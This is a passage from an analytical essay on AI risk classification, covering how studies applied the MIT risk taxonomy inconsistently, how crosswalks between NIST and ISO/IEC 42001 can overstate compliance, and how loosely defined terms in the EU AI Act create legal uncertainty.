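Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put such worries in a separate category, "IP concerns", under legal risks and outside the MIT taxonomy. They found the devaluation of human effort at only one of their 50 companies, and it wasn't one of the ten big technology firms in the sample, which included Apple. Saeri and colleagues, who read Apple's filing for the following year, quote its warning about copyrighted training material as an example of devaluation. The companies and years differ, but much of the gap between 25% and 2% must come from how each team classified copyright concerns.

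Either choice is defensible. Several of the taxonomy's makers worked on the 2026 study, and the definition mentions the reproduction of human creativity. But anyone who reads "25% of the largest companies acknowledge the devaluation of human creativity" probably won't think of a company protecting its patents.

The results on discrimination are harder to explain. The taxonomy separates unfair discrimination, where AI treats groups unequally, from unequal performance, where it works less accurately for some groups. Saeri and colleagues found discrimination at 41 of the 100 largest companies and unequal performance at four. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found the reverse pattern, with discrimination at three of their 50 companies and unequal performance at ten. Companies often write only that a system may be "biased", which fits both subdivisions, so the two teams may have classified the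 same wording differently. This can't be checked from the agreement figures, because Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report kappas of 0.60 to 0.82 for their four broad categories but none for the MIT subdivisions. In the 2026 study, two people labelling the same passage agreed, on average, on only 48% to 64% of the labels that either had used.

Similar names can also refer to different risks. In the MIT taxonomy, "competitive dynamics" means that developers or states race each other and release unsafe systems as a result. None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged this risk. American companies often write about competition over AI, averaging eight sentences per filing in the 50-company sample, but they mean that a rival might get ahead of them.

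In the news study, Allaham and colleagues report their results in the seven MIT areas and say they used the taxonomy's subdivisions in their instructions to the model. But the instructions printed in their appendix list 32 other categories, such as "humanness" and "media impacts", and nothing shows how these were converted into the seven areas. The definition of "existential threats" also seems to be a copying mistake, since it describes unequal access to AI in almost the same words as the definition of "ethical impact". The MIT taxonomy puts inequality under socioeconomic harms and AI that could cause mass harm under system safety.

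Perhaps the appendix contains the wrong instructions. The model's average F1 score was 0.90 on 300 harms that the researchers had sorted by hand into the seven areas, so its output largely matched their reading. But another team couldn't use the published instructions to repeat the study, or to tell which area a story about a novelist's copyright would go in.

Broad findings are less affected by these differences than precise ones. Both company studies found AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons among the most common concerns, at 27 of 50 companies in one and 35 of 100 in the other. Neither found a company that worried about people losing a shared sense of reality. The taxonomy therefore works fairly well as a shared reference for researchers who want to see what others have found, but they can't safely compare percentages from different studies until someone has compared the instructions.

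### What a crosswalk loses

Organisations that already use different schemes often connect them with a crosswalk. NIST publishes one between its AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The framework is voluntary and describes 72 subcategories of practices under four functions. Auditors can certify organisations against the ISO standard, which requires them to list every control and justify including or excluding it. A company that follows one can use the crosswalk to find similar parts of the other, so it doesn't have to start again.

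Trouble begins when somebody treats "covers similar ground" as "is the same". Here is a small invented crosswalk between an engineering team's tasks and an auditor's headings:

| Engineers' task | Auditor's heading |
|---|---|
| Test for bias | Checks before release; Effects on people |
| Test for accuracy | Checks before release |
| Test for security | Checks before release |
| Consult the people affected | Effects on people |

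The engineers' task "test for bias" falls under both of the auditor's headings, "checks before release" and "effects on people". In the engineers' terms, the first heading covers the tests for bias, accuracy and security, and the second covers the test for bias and the consultation. Translating the one task into the auditor's terms and back therefore produces four tasks.

Translating a task into its matching headings and back gives every task that shares at least one of those headings. The result is the original task alone only if no other task shares any of its headings. Even for "test for accuracy", which matches a single heading, the result is three tasks.

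The extra tasks can lead to false evidence. Suppose 60 companies test for accuracy and only ten of them also test for bias. The auditor's records correctly list all 60 under "checks before release". If a regulator translates that heading back into "test for bias", it will wrongly credit 50 companies with testing for bias.

A better crosswalk records how each pair of items matches. NIST's guidance on comparing standards distinguishes items that are equal from items that overlap or where one contains the other. With such labels, the regulator would see that accuracy testing is only part of "checks before release", so an entry under that heading doesn't prove that any particular test took place. Keeping each company's original entry beside the translated one would prevent the error. But labelling takes time, and the people doing it have to agree on what each item means, which many organisations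 hoped the crosswalk would let them avoid.

A crosswalk also can't change what an audit examined. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages its AI, while the AI Act's conformity assessment covers a particular high-risk system. A vendor could have excellent procedures and still supply a ranker that marks down older applicants.

### Loose words and heavy fines

Supporters of loose categories can argue that Grinnell could not have built the museum's collection if he had first made everyone agree on a theory of species. Loose wording also leaves room for local knowledge. Hospitals and banks both need accurate systems, but a missed tumour and a wrongly refused loan call for different tests, so a single definition of accuracy would probably suit neither. Governments may also agree on a loose phrase when they would never agree on its precise meaning.

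The argument for giving each category a single meaning rests on the legal consequences. A provider that breaches its high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, so it needs to know in advance whether it has those duties. Two companies that sell the same ranker should also get the same answer in Madrid and in Warsaw. And when companies classify their own products, a loose boundary lets their lawyers choose the reading that costs least, an incentive that the trappers who filled in Grinnell's form did not have.

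The second argument is stronger for deciding whether a duty applies, but the first is stronger for most other questions. A lawyer and an engineer can have different ideas of why a ranker is dangerous, as long as they agree on whether it is high-risk.

Several institutions can make a term's meaning more precise, but each has limits. The EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act in rulings that bind every member state, but it has to wait for a case and can't merge two definitions that legislators deliberately wrote differently. The Commission can issue guidance sooner and include dozens of examples, but its guidance isn't binding.

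Technical standards help engineers most, because a standard can turn a phrase such as "an appropriate level of accuracy" into a test. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally recognised, is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't create that presumption. Standards also don't settle whether a system is high-risk, and they don't end legal disputes. In a 2016 case about crushed stone that had cracked the floors and ceilings of an Irish building, the Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret a harmonised standard.

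Only legislators can give "safety component" one meaning, and they may have good reasons not to. An easier solution is to follow the example of Grinnell's form, on which collectors recorded facts and left the theory to the biologists. The slicer's manufacturer could record whether the detector uses machine learning, whether anyone can buy it separately, whether the slicer works without it, and whether it is meant to protect people, property or both. An engineer can answer those questions without knowing either law. The lawyer can then apply each definition to the same four answers, and the auditor can check the answers against the machine.
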